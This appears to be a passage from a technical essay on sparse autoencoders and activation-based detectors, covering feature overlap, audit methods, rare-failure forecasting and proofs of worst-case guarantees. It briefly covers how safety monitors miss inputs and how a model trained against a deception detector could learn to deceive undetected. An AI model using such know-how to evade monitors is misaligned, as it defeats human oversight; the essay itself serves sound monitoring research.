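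An SAE can also reconstruct well but detect features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap between features. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as the overlap grew, but their F1 scores fell. The researchers think these SAEs use accidental overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

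Even this benchmark hardly tests rare combinations. Its rarest features are each active on about one input in 2,000, so two of them, if independent, would both be active on about one input in 4 million. The probes' test set had only about 400,000 inputs, and detection was measured only for the more frequent features. The feature directions also start out random, and a short optimisation then pushes them apart, so a pair with an overlap of 0.3 or more is extremely unlikely.

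Adding rare combinations to the tests would be fairly easy. The benchmark generates about 300,000 inputs a second, so a combination that occurs once in 4 million inputs would turn up about every 13 seconds. A researcher could also insert a few high-overlap feature pairs and measure each detector on the inputs where both features are active.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

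Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its decoder directions match the true features, but a latent can pass this geometric test without working as a detector. Shi and colleagues make a related distinction in their scale of evidence, which requires researchers to change a feature and measure the effect before they claim to explain the network's computation.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, ran such interventions on a toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well. The audit compared a good SAE with a deliberately poor one, each with 128 latents. It counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. It then activated each feature by itself on 500 inputs and switched off the matching latent to see what changed.

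The good SAE recovered all 22 features. For two of them (9%), the matching latent did not fire on any of the 500 inputs, so switching it off had no effect. Both matches had a cosine above 0.999. In the poor SAE, the matching latent did not fire for three of the 18 recovered features (17%).

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, which comes from an earlier run. It refers to 17 of the 22 best matches in the poor SAE, most of which were too weak to count as recovered. The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone who trusts a latent because it matches well.

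Both failures in the good SAE came from opposed pairs like those described earlier, with overlaps of about −0.9998 and −0.9999. The SAE used a single latent for each pair, which fired for one feature and stayed at zero for the other. The latents' directions still worked for editing. Pushing one of these latents in reverse changed the output for the undetected feature 310 times as much as it changed the outputs for other features on average.

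A tester can easily find this kind of failure by presenting the feature a few times and checking whether the latent fires. A moderate overlap is harder to find because it causes errors only when another feature is active. The audit presented features one at a time, so it could not have detected them.

The audit then examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The true directions are unknown here, so it estimated each one from the difference between the two groups of prompts and lowered the required cosine to 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired on its concept. Seven matches are too few for a useful estimate, and eight prompts can't distinguish a latent that never fires from one that fires occasionally.

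One latent was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The audit does not establish why. The SAE may have too few separate directions for these concepts, or the directions estimated from so few prompts may share a component that has little to do with the concepts.

### Why developers want to monitor activations

Developers have a growing reason to use such detectors despite their weaknesses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team is worried that monitors reading only a model's outputs and written reasoning could become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to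 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team has also shifted towards safety work that could help within 18 months.

If a feature detector is one of several checks, a rare collision does harm only if the other checks fail on the same input. That protection is weakest when a model doesn't write down its reasoning, because a monitor that reads text may then have nothing to detect.

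## How can a harmful pair be found before it causes an error?

An auditor can compare a detector's readout with every known feature direction in about a second, which gives a list of the features most likely to disturb it. The auditor can then write texts that contain those features and see whether the detector fails. Researchers can also try to extrapolate from the most extreme results of a small test to failures that nobody suspects. All of these methods can miss a pair if one of its features never appears in the auditor's data.

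### Scanning every pair

A dictionary of a million directions has about 500 billion pairs. In 4,096 dimensions, comparing them all takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. A modern AI accelerator can do 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ per second, so the scan takes 4 to 40 seconds. Saving every overlap would take about a terabyte, so the program should work through the dictionary in blocks and save only the pairs whose overlap exceeds a chosen limit. With 12 million latents, as in the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, the scan would take 10 to 100 minutes. An auditor checking a single detector needs only one comparison per feature, which a laptop can handle.

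The comparison should use the detector's readout direction rᵢ, because the cross-talk from feature j into detector i is (rᵢ · fⱼ) sⱼ. A scan of an SAE's decoder directions alone would flag many harmless pairs, because separate encoders can offset the overlap. Feature B can also disturb the detector for A even if A has no effect on the detector for B.

Overlap alone is a poor ranking, just as raw connection size was in the small model of Turner and colleagues. A better score multiplies rᵢ · fⱼ by a high value of the other feature's strength, such as its 99.9th percentile when active. Here are three invented features and a detector with a threshold of 1:

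| Feature | Dot product with readout | High strength | Cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal boilerplate | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Base64 text | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Chess notation | −0.30 | 5 | −1.5 |

Legal boilerplate has the largest overlap but can't set off the detector by itself. Base64 text can, and chess notation can hide the detector's own feature at any strength below 2.5.

The auditor should also record how often each feature is active together with the detector's own feature, but shouldn't discard a pair because that number is zero. The effective interference measure of Costa and Tolooshams is zero for any pair never active together, however much the two overlap. That is reasonable for describing what an SAE does on ordinary text, but in an audit it would remove the pairs that faced the least pressure to separate during training.

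Besides, B can cause a false alarm when A is absent. Misses can also make the recorded rate of co-occurrence wrong. If chess notation always pushes the detector for A below its threshold, A and chess notation will never be recorded together, even if they often occur together.

Most pairs at the top of the list will probably be related features. Zhang and Wang compared automatic descriptions for 95,206 pairs of latents and found that, on average, the descriptions were more alike when the directions overlapped more. An auditor can filter out pairs with similar descriptions, but many pairs may remain. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched SAEs for two small models and found 459,229 pairs with an overlap above 0.4, dissimilar descriptions and a counterpart in the other model. Repeating the scan on a second dictionary would help identify overlaps that come from the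 SAE rather than the model.

A scan of pairs can also miss combinations of features. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features can jointly activate a third even if each overlaps little with it. For a single linear detector, adding the k largest scores gives the worst possible total, but it doesn't show whether any real text activates all k features at once.

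### Testing a suspect pair

A high score is only a prediction that the detector will fail. An auditor could test it as follows, for a detector of feature A:

1. Choose 100 suspect features with the largest scores, half positive and half negative, and leave out any whose meaning is related to A.
2. Choose a control for each suspect. The control should be about as common, as strong and as unrelated to A, but its direction should be almost perpendicular to the detector's readout.
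3. For each of these 200 features, collect or write ten passages that contain the feature without A and ten that contain both. People or a separate language model should check for A by reading the text, because labels from the detector would hide its own errors.
4. Check that the suspect or control feature is strongly active on the tokens that the detector reads. A feature in one sentence may not be active in the next.
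5. Rewrite each passage without the suspect or control feature, changing as little else as possible, and run the detector on both versions.
6. Compare the change in the detector's reading with the predicted cross-talk, and compare the error rates for suspects and controls.

If the detector fails on 30% of the suspect passages and 2% of the control passages, overlap probably causes most of the difference. If it fails on 30% of both, it is more likely failing because the text is unusual. The size of the change in the detector's reading is another check, since a feature with twice the predicted cross-talk should shift the reading about twice as much.

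Rewriting the passage is more informative than subtracting the suspect feature's estimated contribution from the activation vector and checking whether the error disappears, because the model has to process the new text. Subtraction changes the reading of a linear detector at the same layer by the predicted amount simply by arithmetic.

The experiment needs 4,000 passages and their rewritten versions, or less than a million tokens if each has about 100. A random test would need about 300 million tokens to have a good chance of including even one example of the rare combination in the last section. Ten passages are enough to detect a serious collision. If the collision causes an error half the time, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that none of the ten passages will show an error. With an ordinary error rate of 1%, a harmless feature has about a 0.4% chance of producing two or more errors in ten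 passages. The auditor could therefore use new passages to retest every feature that produced at least two errors.

Matching controls to suspects by description alone would leave the suspects somewhat more related to A than the controls are. Gong and colleagues took 3,800 high-overlap pairs with dissimilar descriptions and matched each with a low-overlap pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. When they asked a language model which of the two pairs was more closely related, it chose the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An auditor could reduce this problem by also matching on a language model's ratings of how related the features are.

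The closest published study is probably the earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues on predicting a model's wrong answers. They used existing questions, left generating new ones to future work, and compared their ranking with a random order rather than matched controls. Gong and colleagues did compare high-overlap, low-overlap and random features by adding related text to prompts. The high-overlap features had the largest effect on the output in some models and subjects but not in others.

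Testing a suspected pair shows how often the detector fails when the combination occurs, but not how often the combination occurs. If the combination occurs in one token in 100 million and the detector fails half the time it does, the detector will make about 5,000 errors in a trillion tokens. If the combination never occurs outside the test, the collision may not matter, unless someone creates the combination deliberately.

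### Forecasting from a small test

An auditor can extrapolate from small tests without suspecting a particular pair. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such tests to forecast failures among many more queries. For each query, they measured the probability of a bad output instead of recording whether one sample was bad, so a test can contain useful information about risk even if it produces no failures.

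They found that the probability for the worst query grows in a fairly regular way as the number of queries, n, increases:

−ln p(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

Here p(n) is the probability of a bad output for the worst of n queries, and C and c are positive constants estimated from the test. For example, if that probability is about one in 9 million for the worst of 100 queries and about one in 3,000 for the worst of 1,000, then −ln p halves from 16 to 8. If −ln p halves again with each further tenfold increase in n, the probability will be 1.8% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13.5% for the worst of 100,000.

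The formula comes from extreme-value theory. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln p) has the kind of tail that leads to a Gumbel distribution, which also described the largest overlap among random directions. In such a tail, this score rises linearly with ln n. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores, because a fit to all the queries would mostly reflect typical ones.

Their main experiments used requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test results, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

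About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the large average error must come partly from a minority that were very far off. For forecasts of 90,000 queries from 900, the share was 86%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This is encouraging because underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

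The method did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given level of risk. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, while the simpler method's were typically off by a factor of more than 2,000. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the model's instructions. Its average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

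Jones and colleagues describe their extrapolation as covering up to three orders of magnitude. They didn't test the six orders needed to go from a thousand queries to a billion, because checking the prediction would have been too expensive.

### When the tail gives no warning

An auditor could apply the same idea to a detector by taking its highest readings on texts without its feature and extrapolating from them to estimate how often readings exceed the threshold. This should work reasonably well if false alarms come from many small overlaps that occasionally add up, because the rare readings are then more extreme versions of common ones.

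It fails for an isolated pair. Suppose ordinary cross-talk follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the threshold is 1.2. Ordinary cross-talk then causes a false alarm on about one token in a billion. Suppose feature B is also active on one token in 10 million and adds 1.5 to the reading, as in the original example of A and B. B sets off the detector about 93% of the time when it is active, so the actual false-alarm rate is about 90 times higher.

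A test of a million tokens has a 90% chance of not including B. The highest reading would then typically be about 0.95, and the ten highest readings would be the same as if B didn't exist. Even a perfect forecast of ordinary cross-talk would therefore be about 90 times too low. A larger test would help only if it included B.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that the choice of test queries can affect the forecast. They also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries seen in use.

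Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests without trying to get around the model's safeguards. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28%, so a low risk on one input is weak evidence of a low risk on similar inputs. This result concerns harmful answers, however, and may have nothing to do with overlap.

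### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Researchers have also tried to measure rare failures directly without running billions of tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gave this problem its current form. It estimated how often random inputs would make small language models with one to four layers produce a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, and the researchers checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples.

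The most accurate of the methods tested used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for that. If a type of failure is 1,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, each one found in the test counts as a thousandth of a failure. This works only if the test finds some failures.

Another of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each activation vector into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, as if the parts were independent. With n inputs, this gives n² artificial activation vectors. In principle, these can include combinations of features that never occurred together in the sample, which a search for rare collisions requires. Both features would still have to appear somewhere in the sample. Wu and Hilton also tested the method on output tokens, not on detectors.

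Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and tasks in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

Their own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. An event with a probability of one in 100 million, for example, could be eight successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, varies them slightly, and repeats this with a stricter requirement. Its estimates were less biased overall but more scattered. Some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations didn't match the real one in the tails. An isolated collision would probably cause the same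 problem, since a distribution fitted to ordinary activations would give almost no weight to a feature that rarely appears.

Newer methods can handle complete responses. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then correct for the alteration. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a similar approach and reports that estimates can be unreliable if the altered model rarely produces some of the important failures. Methods that avoid sampling altogether are at an earlier stage. The one in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies to untrained networks with random weights.

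An overlap scan could make importance sampling more useful for testing detectors. The auditor would fill the test with texts that contain the features flagged by the scan, then weight the errors by how common those features are in normal use. The estimate would still leave out any collision the scan missed.

### Features missing from the dictionary

A scan can compare only the directions in the dictionary, and tests of suspect pairs depend on the scan. Extrapolation works without a dictionary but needs a sample whose tail reflects the failure. All three methods therefore have trouble with a feature that is absent from the data, and SAEs can also miss features that are present.

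*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes an SAE with 1,536 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure". An SAE with 768 latents for the same model has no equivalent, and its nearest latents overlap with the "make sure" direction by only about 0.3. A scan of the smaller dictionary would miss every collision involving that direction. Larger dictionaries can have similar gaps. In both Gemini SAEs studied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the same latent was the best match for words starting with "ac" and words starting with "ak", so a scan of those best matches couldn't measure the overlap between the two features.

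Combining SAEs from several random seeds would add some of the missing directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that latents from different seeds matched less closely as the dictionaries grew, and more closely with longer training. A single large dictionary may therefore be less complete than its size suggests.

SAEs also leave part of each activation vector unexplained, and this residual can affect a detector. Costa and Tolooshams explain that if an SAE chose the best possible strengths for its active latents, the residual would be perpendicular to all of their decoder directions. The residual would then not affect a detector that used one of those directions as its readout. But a probe or a separate encoder usually has a different readout, so the residual can still affect it.

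The auditor can at least measure this effect. If a probe reads 1.5 and the active latents account for 0.4, the other 1.1 comes from the residual or from any constant the probe adds. The auditor might find a missing feature by collecting the tokens with the largest unexplained readings and looking for what they have in common, provided the feature appears in the sample.

The scan could also include directions from the model's own weights, such as the vector for every token in its vocabulary. These require no sample of text, so they would cover even tokens that never appeared in the SAE's training data. The scan could still miss a rare concept that the model computes from context.

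## What would a worst-case guarantee for a safety-relevant detector require?

A worst-case guarantee would require a proof that no allowed combination of other features can push the detector's reading across its threshold. For one linear detector, this condition is easy to write down and quick to check, but random directions at the scale of a language model fail it by a wide margin. A usable guarantee therefore has to cover fewer combinations, fewer interfering features or fewer detectors.

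### The condition for one detector

Suppose a detector for feature A uses a readout direction r, scaled so that A at strength 1 adds 1 to the reading. Any other feature j adds at most r · fⱼ times j's greatest possible strength. This amount is j's contribution, and it can be positive or negative.

If A is absent, up to k other features can be active. The highest false reading comes from the k features with the largest positive contributions, so false alarms are impossible if

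sum of the k largest positive contributions + residual limit < threshold

The residual limit is the largest possible size of r · e, where e is the part of the activations that the features don't explain.

If A is present, only k − 1 other features can be active with it. Misses are impossible if

weakest signal − sum of the k − 1 largest negative contributions (in size) − residual limit > threshold

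A threshold that satisfies both conditions exists only if the weakest signal is larger than the two sums plus twice the residual limit.

Of the three invented features from the earlier scan, legal boilerplate contributes 0.3, base64 text 2.0 and chess notation −1.5. With k = 2 and a residual limit of 0.1, the threshold must be above 2.4. The detector is then guaranteed to catch A only if A is stronger than 4.0.

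These sums are much tighter than the earlier coherence bound because they use each feature's own overlap. If every combination of up to k features can occur and the residual can reach its limit, the condition is also necessary, because some input then produces exactly the worst reading.

### What an auditor would have to know

The sums include only features in the dictionary, so the residual limit has to cover the contribution of any missing feature. Features that aren't single directions need separate treatment. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation vector as a sum of points on curves or surfaces, one for each active concept. The condition extends to this case if each concept's contribution is taken to be the readout's highest value anywhere on its curve or surface. For example, suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 5 around zero, and the readout has a component of length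 0.1 in the circle's plane. The days can then contribute at most 0.5. An SAE might cover the same circle with several latents, and adding up their contributions could overstate the risk by including impossible mixtures of days.

The auditor also needs an upper limit on each feature's strength, which the highest value in a sample does not provide. Many models rescale their activation vectors to a roughly fixed length before each layer uses them, and this puts a hard limit on any reading. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this kind in its proofs. The limit is loose, however. If an ordinary activation vector contains 100 equally strong and nearly perpendicular features, the limit is about ten times the reading from each one.

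A limit on k is hard to establish for the model, even though it is easy to impose on an SAE. A TopK SAE uses at most k latents at a time by leaving everything else in the residual. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) reports that for ordinary SAEs with 64 active latents, the residual's length averaged 34% of the activation vector's length in a middle layer of Pythia-70M and 49% in a layer of Qwen2.5-3B.

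A residual of that size could overwhelm a detector if it pointed along the readout. An activation vector made of 100 perpendicular features at strength 1 has length 10, so a residual 34% as long could add 3.4 to a reading. In 4,096 dimensions, a residual in a random direction would typically add only about 0.05. The auditor therefore needs a limit on r · e, because a limit on the length of e alone is nearly useless.

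Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on the residual for SAEs, mainly on GPT-2. They collect the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produce at one layer and take the smallest convex region that contains them. A verifier program then bounds every coordinate of the residual over the whole region. The bound was below 1 per coordinate at layer 1 of GPT-2 and rose in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad inputs rose too, so the increase wasn't just looseness in the proof.

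Limiting the error to 1 per coordinate still allows a large error in a detector, because GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. For a typical readout r of length 1, the errors could add up to about 22. A verifier could bound the detector's error, r · e, directly, which would probably give a much smaller number.

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the SAE for layer 6 to make it easier to verify. This cut the proved limit by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest latents on a sentence, there were only two or three that they could prove would remain among the strongest under paraphrase. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word.

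The strength of the weakest signal is an assumption about the model's behaviour that can't be verified by measuring overlaps. Every case of deception that matters would have to activate the "deception" feature at least that strongly. In the earlier study of a trigger phrase for French, probes for natural French missed the triggered signal in several layers, and no bound on cross-talk would have prevented those misses.

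### Ten million random directions

Suppose N = 10 million features have random directions in D = 4,096 dimensions, and k = 100 of them are active at once, each with strength 1. Suppose also that the readout is A's own direction and there is no residual.

Typical combinations of features rarely cause false alarms. The readout's overlaps with the other features vary around zero by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so the total cross-talk from 100 randomly chosen features is typically about √100/64, or 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector raises a false alarm on about 7 in 10,000 such combinations.

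The worst combination is the 100 features with the largest positive overlaps, the top 1 in 100,000. In a normal distribution, these lie at least 4.27 standard deviations above zero and average about 4.48. Their average overlap is therefore 4.48/64, or 0.07, and together they produce a reading of 7.0. If A is active, the 99 features with the most negative overlaps lower the reading by about 6.9.

The detector can therefore read 7.0 when A is absent and −5.9 when A is present, so no threshold separates the two cases. For a threshold to work, A would need a strength above 13.9 while every other feature stayed at 1.

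The seven features with the largest positive overlaps are typically enough to push the reading above 0.5 and cause an error. For this detector, the condition holds only if about six or fewer features are active at once. Covering all combinations of 100 random directions would take about 800,000 dimensions, almost 200 times as many as the layer has.

There are about 10⁵⁴² ways to choose 100 features from 10 million, and probably no text will ever contain the worst combination. A guarantee could reasonably exclude that combination if the auditor could show that it and all combinations close to it are impossible.

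### Excluding impossible combinations

Some features do exclude each other. The main language of a sentence can't be both Welsh and Korean, for instance, so the worst-case sum only needs to include one of those features. But rules like this help surprisingly little in the example:

| Which features can be active | Highest false reading with 100 active |
|---|---|
| Any of the 10 million | 7.0 |
| One from each of 100 exclusive groups of 100,000 | 6.9 |
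| Any of 1,000 randomly chosen features | 2.7 |
| Any of 200 randomly chosen features | 1.2 |

With 100 exclusive groups, each group still contains a feature with a large positive overlap. Even when only 200 features are possible, about half have positive overlaps, and those can all be active together. An exclusion rule helps a lot only if it stops features that push the reading in the same direction from being active together.

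The auditor also has to justify calling a combination of features impossible. A combination that never appeared in a trillion tokens of ordinary text may be easy to write on purpose, for example by pasting unrelated passages into one prompt. The auditor would have to test whether such a prompt activates all the features on the same token.

### Naming the features to guard against

An auditor could instead list the features most likely to confuse the detector, such as fiction, sarcasm and quotation for a deception detector, and ask for a guarantee that covers only those. A readout perpendicular to every listed feature gets no cross-talk from them, however strongly they are active and in any combination.

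Cancelling the listed features makes the readout longer, and a longer readout picks up more cross-talk from everything not on the list. The increase is small when the listed features overlap little with A. For 50 features with ordinary random overlaps, the new readout is only about 0.6% longer than the old one. Features that overlap heavily with A lengthen it much more. Cancelling a single feature with an overlap of 0.9 makes the readout 2.3 times as long.

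In the example, the auditor would make the worst case larger by listing the 100 features with the largest positive overlaps and choosing a readout perpendicular to them. Those 100 directions jointly contain about a third of A's squared length, so the new readout must be about 22% longer to keep A's signal at 1. Another 100 features then have the largest contributions, which add up to about 8.5, compared with 7.0 for the original readout.

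A list is thus a good defence only against confusions that someone can name or a scan can find.

### Accepting a stated failure rate

A guarantee can also allow failures, as long as it includes their rate and the distribution of inputs that rate applies to. In the example, the rate of 7 false alarms in 10,000 applies to random combinations of 100 features.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how weak a signal the detector must catch. If the auditor promises to detect A only at strength 2 or more, the threshold can rise from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the rate to about 8 in 100 billion. The same change barely helps meet the worst-case condition, because that condition requires a strength of 13.9.

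Real inputs aren't random combinations, so the auditor would have to estimate the rate from tests, and tests can't support a rate anywhere near as low as 8 in 100 billion. Like the earlier per-input guarantees, a stated rate stops applying once someone chooses inputs to defeat the detector.

An auditor who combined this approach with a list could rule out errors from the listed features and give a failure rate for cross-talk from all the others.

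### Dictionaries built to carry a guarantee

A decoder that estimates all the features together might handle the example at its existing width, since k log(N/k) is only about 1,150 here. But the decoder's guarantee depends, as before, on a property of the dictionary that is hard to check.

Mendoza-Smith's Expander SAEs are designed to provide a related property. Each latent's direction is nonzero in only w of the D coordinates, which are chosen at random and fixed before training. Small groups of latents then tend to use mostly different coordinates, which makes it hard for their contributions to cancel.

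Two quantities describe how well this works. Suppose every group of up to 2k latents uses at least (1 − ε) × w different coordinates per latent, so that ε measures how much the latents share coordinates. Let β be √w times the largest entry in any direction, which equals 1 if all the nonzero entries have the same size. Mendoza-Smith proves that if

2β²ε < 1

then no two combinations of up to k latents can produce the same activation vector. A stricter condition guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right latents. This method works like the matching pursuit described earlier, except that it recalculates all the strengths after choosing each latent. Both results assume that there is no residual.

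None of the trained SAEs that Mendoza-Smith checked, all for Pythia-70M, met either condition. Counting nonzero entries shows how far off some were. The layer has 512 coordinates, and with k = 64 and w = 50, a group of 128 latents has 6,400 nonzero entries, so ε must be at least 0.92 and 2β²ε at least 1.84. With w = 7, there are 896 entries and the condition could be met, but only if the latents shared coordinates almost as little as the layer allows.

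Recovery can still succeed when the condition isn't met, and Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems as motivation for the design, not as certificates for the trained SAEs. The design saves storage. On Pythia-70M, the SAE with w = 7 has 73 times fewer learned decoder values than an ordinary SAE. When its reconstructions replaced the model's activations, they preserved 82% of the layer's benefit to next-token prediction, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE. Its residual was also larger, at 54% of the activation's length compared with 34%, which is further from the theorem's assumption of no residual.

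The added structure therefore hasn't yet produced a certified SAE, and a certificate would cover only the SAE's latents, which may not match the model's features.

### Protecting only a few detectors

Most of these difficulties come from trying to make every feature readable. An auditor may care about ten detectors among 10 million features, and making only those readable is a much smaller problem.

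As in the earlier scan, checking one detector takes only one row of dot products, or 10 million in the example. Comparing all pairs would take about 5 million times as much computation.

Protecting a detector also takes few dimensions in principle, because only its readout has to avoid the other features' directions, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* emphasises. Ten readouts perpendicular to all the other features would take up 10 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the remaining features would share 4,086, which would raise their mean squared overlap by only about 0.24%. The protected detectors would have no cross-talk from known features, for any k and any feature strengths.

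A developer would probably have to change how the model is trained to get this guarantee. Miller and colleagues' overlap penalty, described earlier, used random samples of an SAE's latents. A penalty on ten chosen rows could check those rows against every latent at each training step, because it needs so few dot products.

The model could keep the protected direction free of interference but represent the same information somewhere else. A training penalty based on a deception detector could also teach the model to deceive without activating the detector. The developer would have to keep testing whether the detector catches known cases, preferably with examples not used in training.

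### What researchers have proved so far

Published proofs about the inside of neural networks cover very small models, very small regions of input, or a property other than correctness.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers with 32 dimensions to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. When run on all 16.8 million possible inputs, the models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on accuracy with much less computation than running every input, by using an understanding of how the models work.

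One proof used about 4 million times less computation than checking every input and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A more compact proof, which relied more on the researchers' explanation of the model, guaranteed only 70.2%. Some of the other proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The bounds became loose for much the same reason as in the detector example. Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of a model, because a more accurate explanation should allow a tighter bound.

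Later work has mostly used general-purpose verifiers, which bound a network's output over a region of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied one to circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They used small image classifiers and required each circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every small change to the chosen images.

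Circuits selected by testing sampled inputs met this requirement only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits selected with the verifier always met it and were only slightly larger. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the sampling method. The sampled circuits' low success rates are good evidence that sampled tests can miss failures very close to the tested inputs, although those failures involve tiny numerical changes that ordinary images may never contain.

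Zhang and colleagues studied whether an attention head in a language model keeps focusing on the same token when the input vectors change slightly. Earlier researchers had grouped two heads in the smallest GPT-2 model together because both respond to repeated words. For changes of up to 0.0005 per coordinate, Zhang and colleagues could certify one of these heads on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one.

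Those changes are too small to turn one word into another. By their calibration, even changes two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. For a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The results for deeper layers depend on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, so those results are not fully proven.

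Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a weaker kind of statement that is easier to scale. Existing methods choose a circuit from a set of examples, and the choice can change when someone swaps a few of them. Anani and colleagues run such a method on many random subsets of the examples. They make a decision about a component only if a large enough share τ of the runs agree, and otherwise abstain. If each run drops each example with probability p, the decision provably survives up to

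ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

edits to the set of examples, rounded down, at a chosen level of confidence. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, that is five edits. The method worked on two kinds of image classifier and on the smallest GPT-2, and the resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate. But a circuit can be stable and still be wrong. The guarantee covers changes to the examples used to find the circuit and provides no limit on errors for new inputs.

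*BlockCert* (2025) uses a theorem checked in the proof language Lean to combine error limits for the blocks of the language model TinyLlama into a limit for the whole model. The theorem is sound, but the error figures for each block came from measurements, so the error on an untested input could exceed them.

Ladner and Althoff hope to chain proofs for separate layers into a proof for a whole language model. In the SAE example they report, the regions they could verify were still about five times too small for that.

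### Whether detectors need worst-case bounds

Results so far give some support to the view that worst-case bounds are out of reach for large models and that developers should combine several imperfect checks instead. Gross and colleagues suggest moving from worst-case assumptions to arguments about typical behaviour. In Mendoza-Smith's experiments, SAEs reconstructed activations reasonably well despite being far from meeting the conditions for a guarantee. No detector yet has such a guarantee, so developers who required one would have no detectors to use.

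Independent checks can also achieve a low combined failure rate even if none is reliable alone. If three monitors each miss 5% of dangerous inputs and their errors are independent, only 1 in 8,000 dangerous inputs gets past all three. Certifying one monitor could easily take more work than adding another.

The opposing argument is that a safety detector exists to catch rare, dangerous inputs, so a good average is irrelevant. Hadad and colleagues call guarantees for circuits "essential" because people want to use circuits for safety. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which an SAE's strongest latents indicate that a request is about growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they indicate workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

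Ladner and Althoff's measurements suggest that this isn't an isolated case. When they replaced one word with a synonym, typically only eight or nine of the 20 strongest latents survived in the worst layer of GPT-2. After a full paraphrase, about two did. They acknowledge that some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model's processing. Overlap need not be the cause, but an attacker could try to exploit the changes whatever their cause.

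If rare combinations occur only by chance, their rarity limits the total harm. But an attacker who chooses the inputs can search for a combination that works and then use it every time.

Multiplying the monitors' individual miss rates is also unreliable when someone searches for inputs that evade them, because their errors may not be independent. If one change of wording defeats all three monitors and appears in 1% of dangerous requests, the combined miss rate is at least 1%, which is 80 times the rate for independent errors. Monitors that read the same activations are especially likely to share such a weakness.

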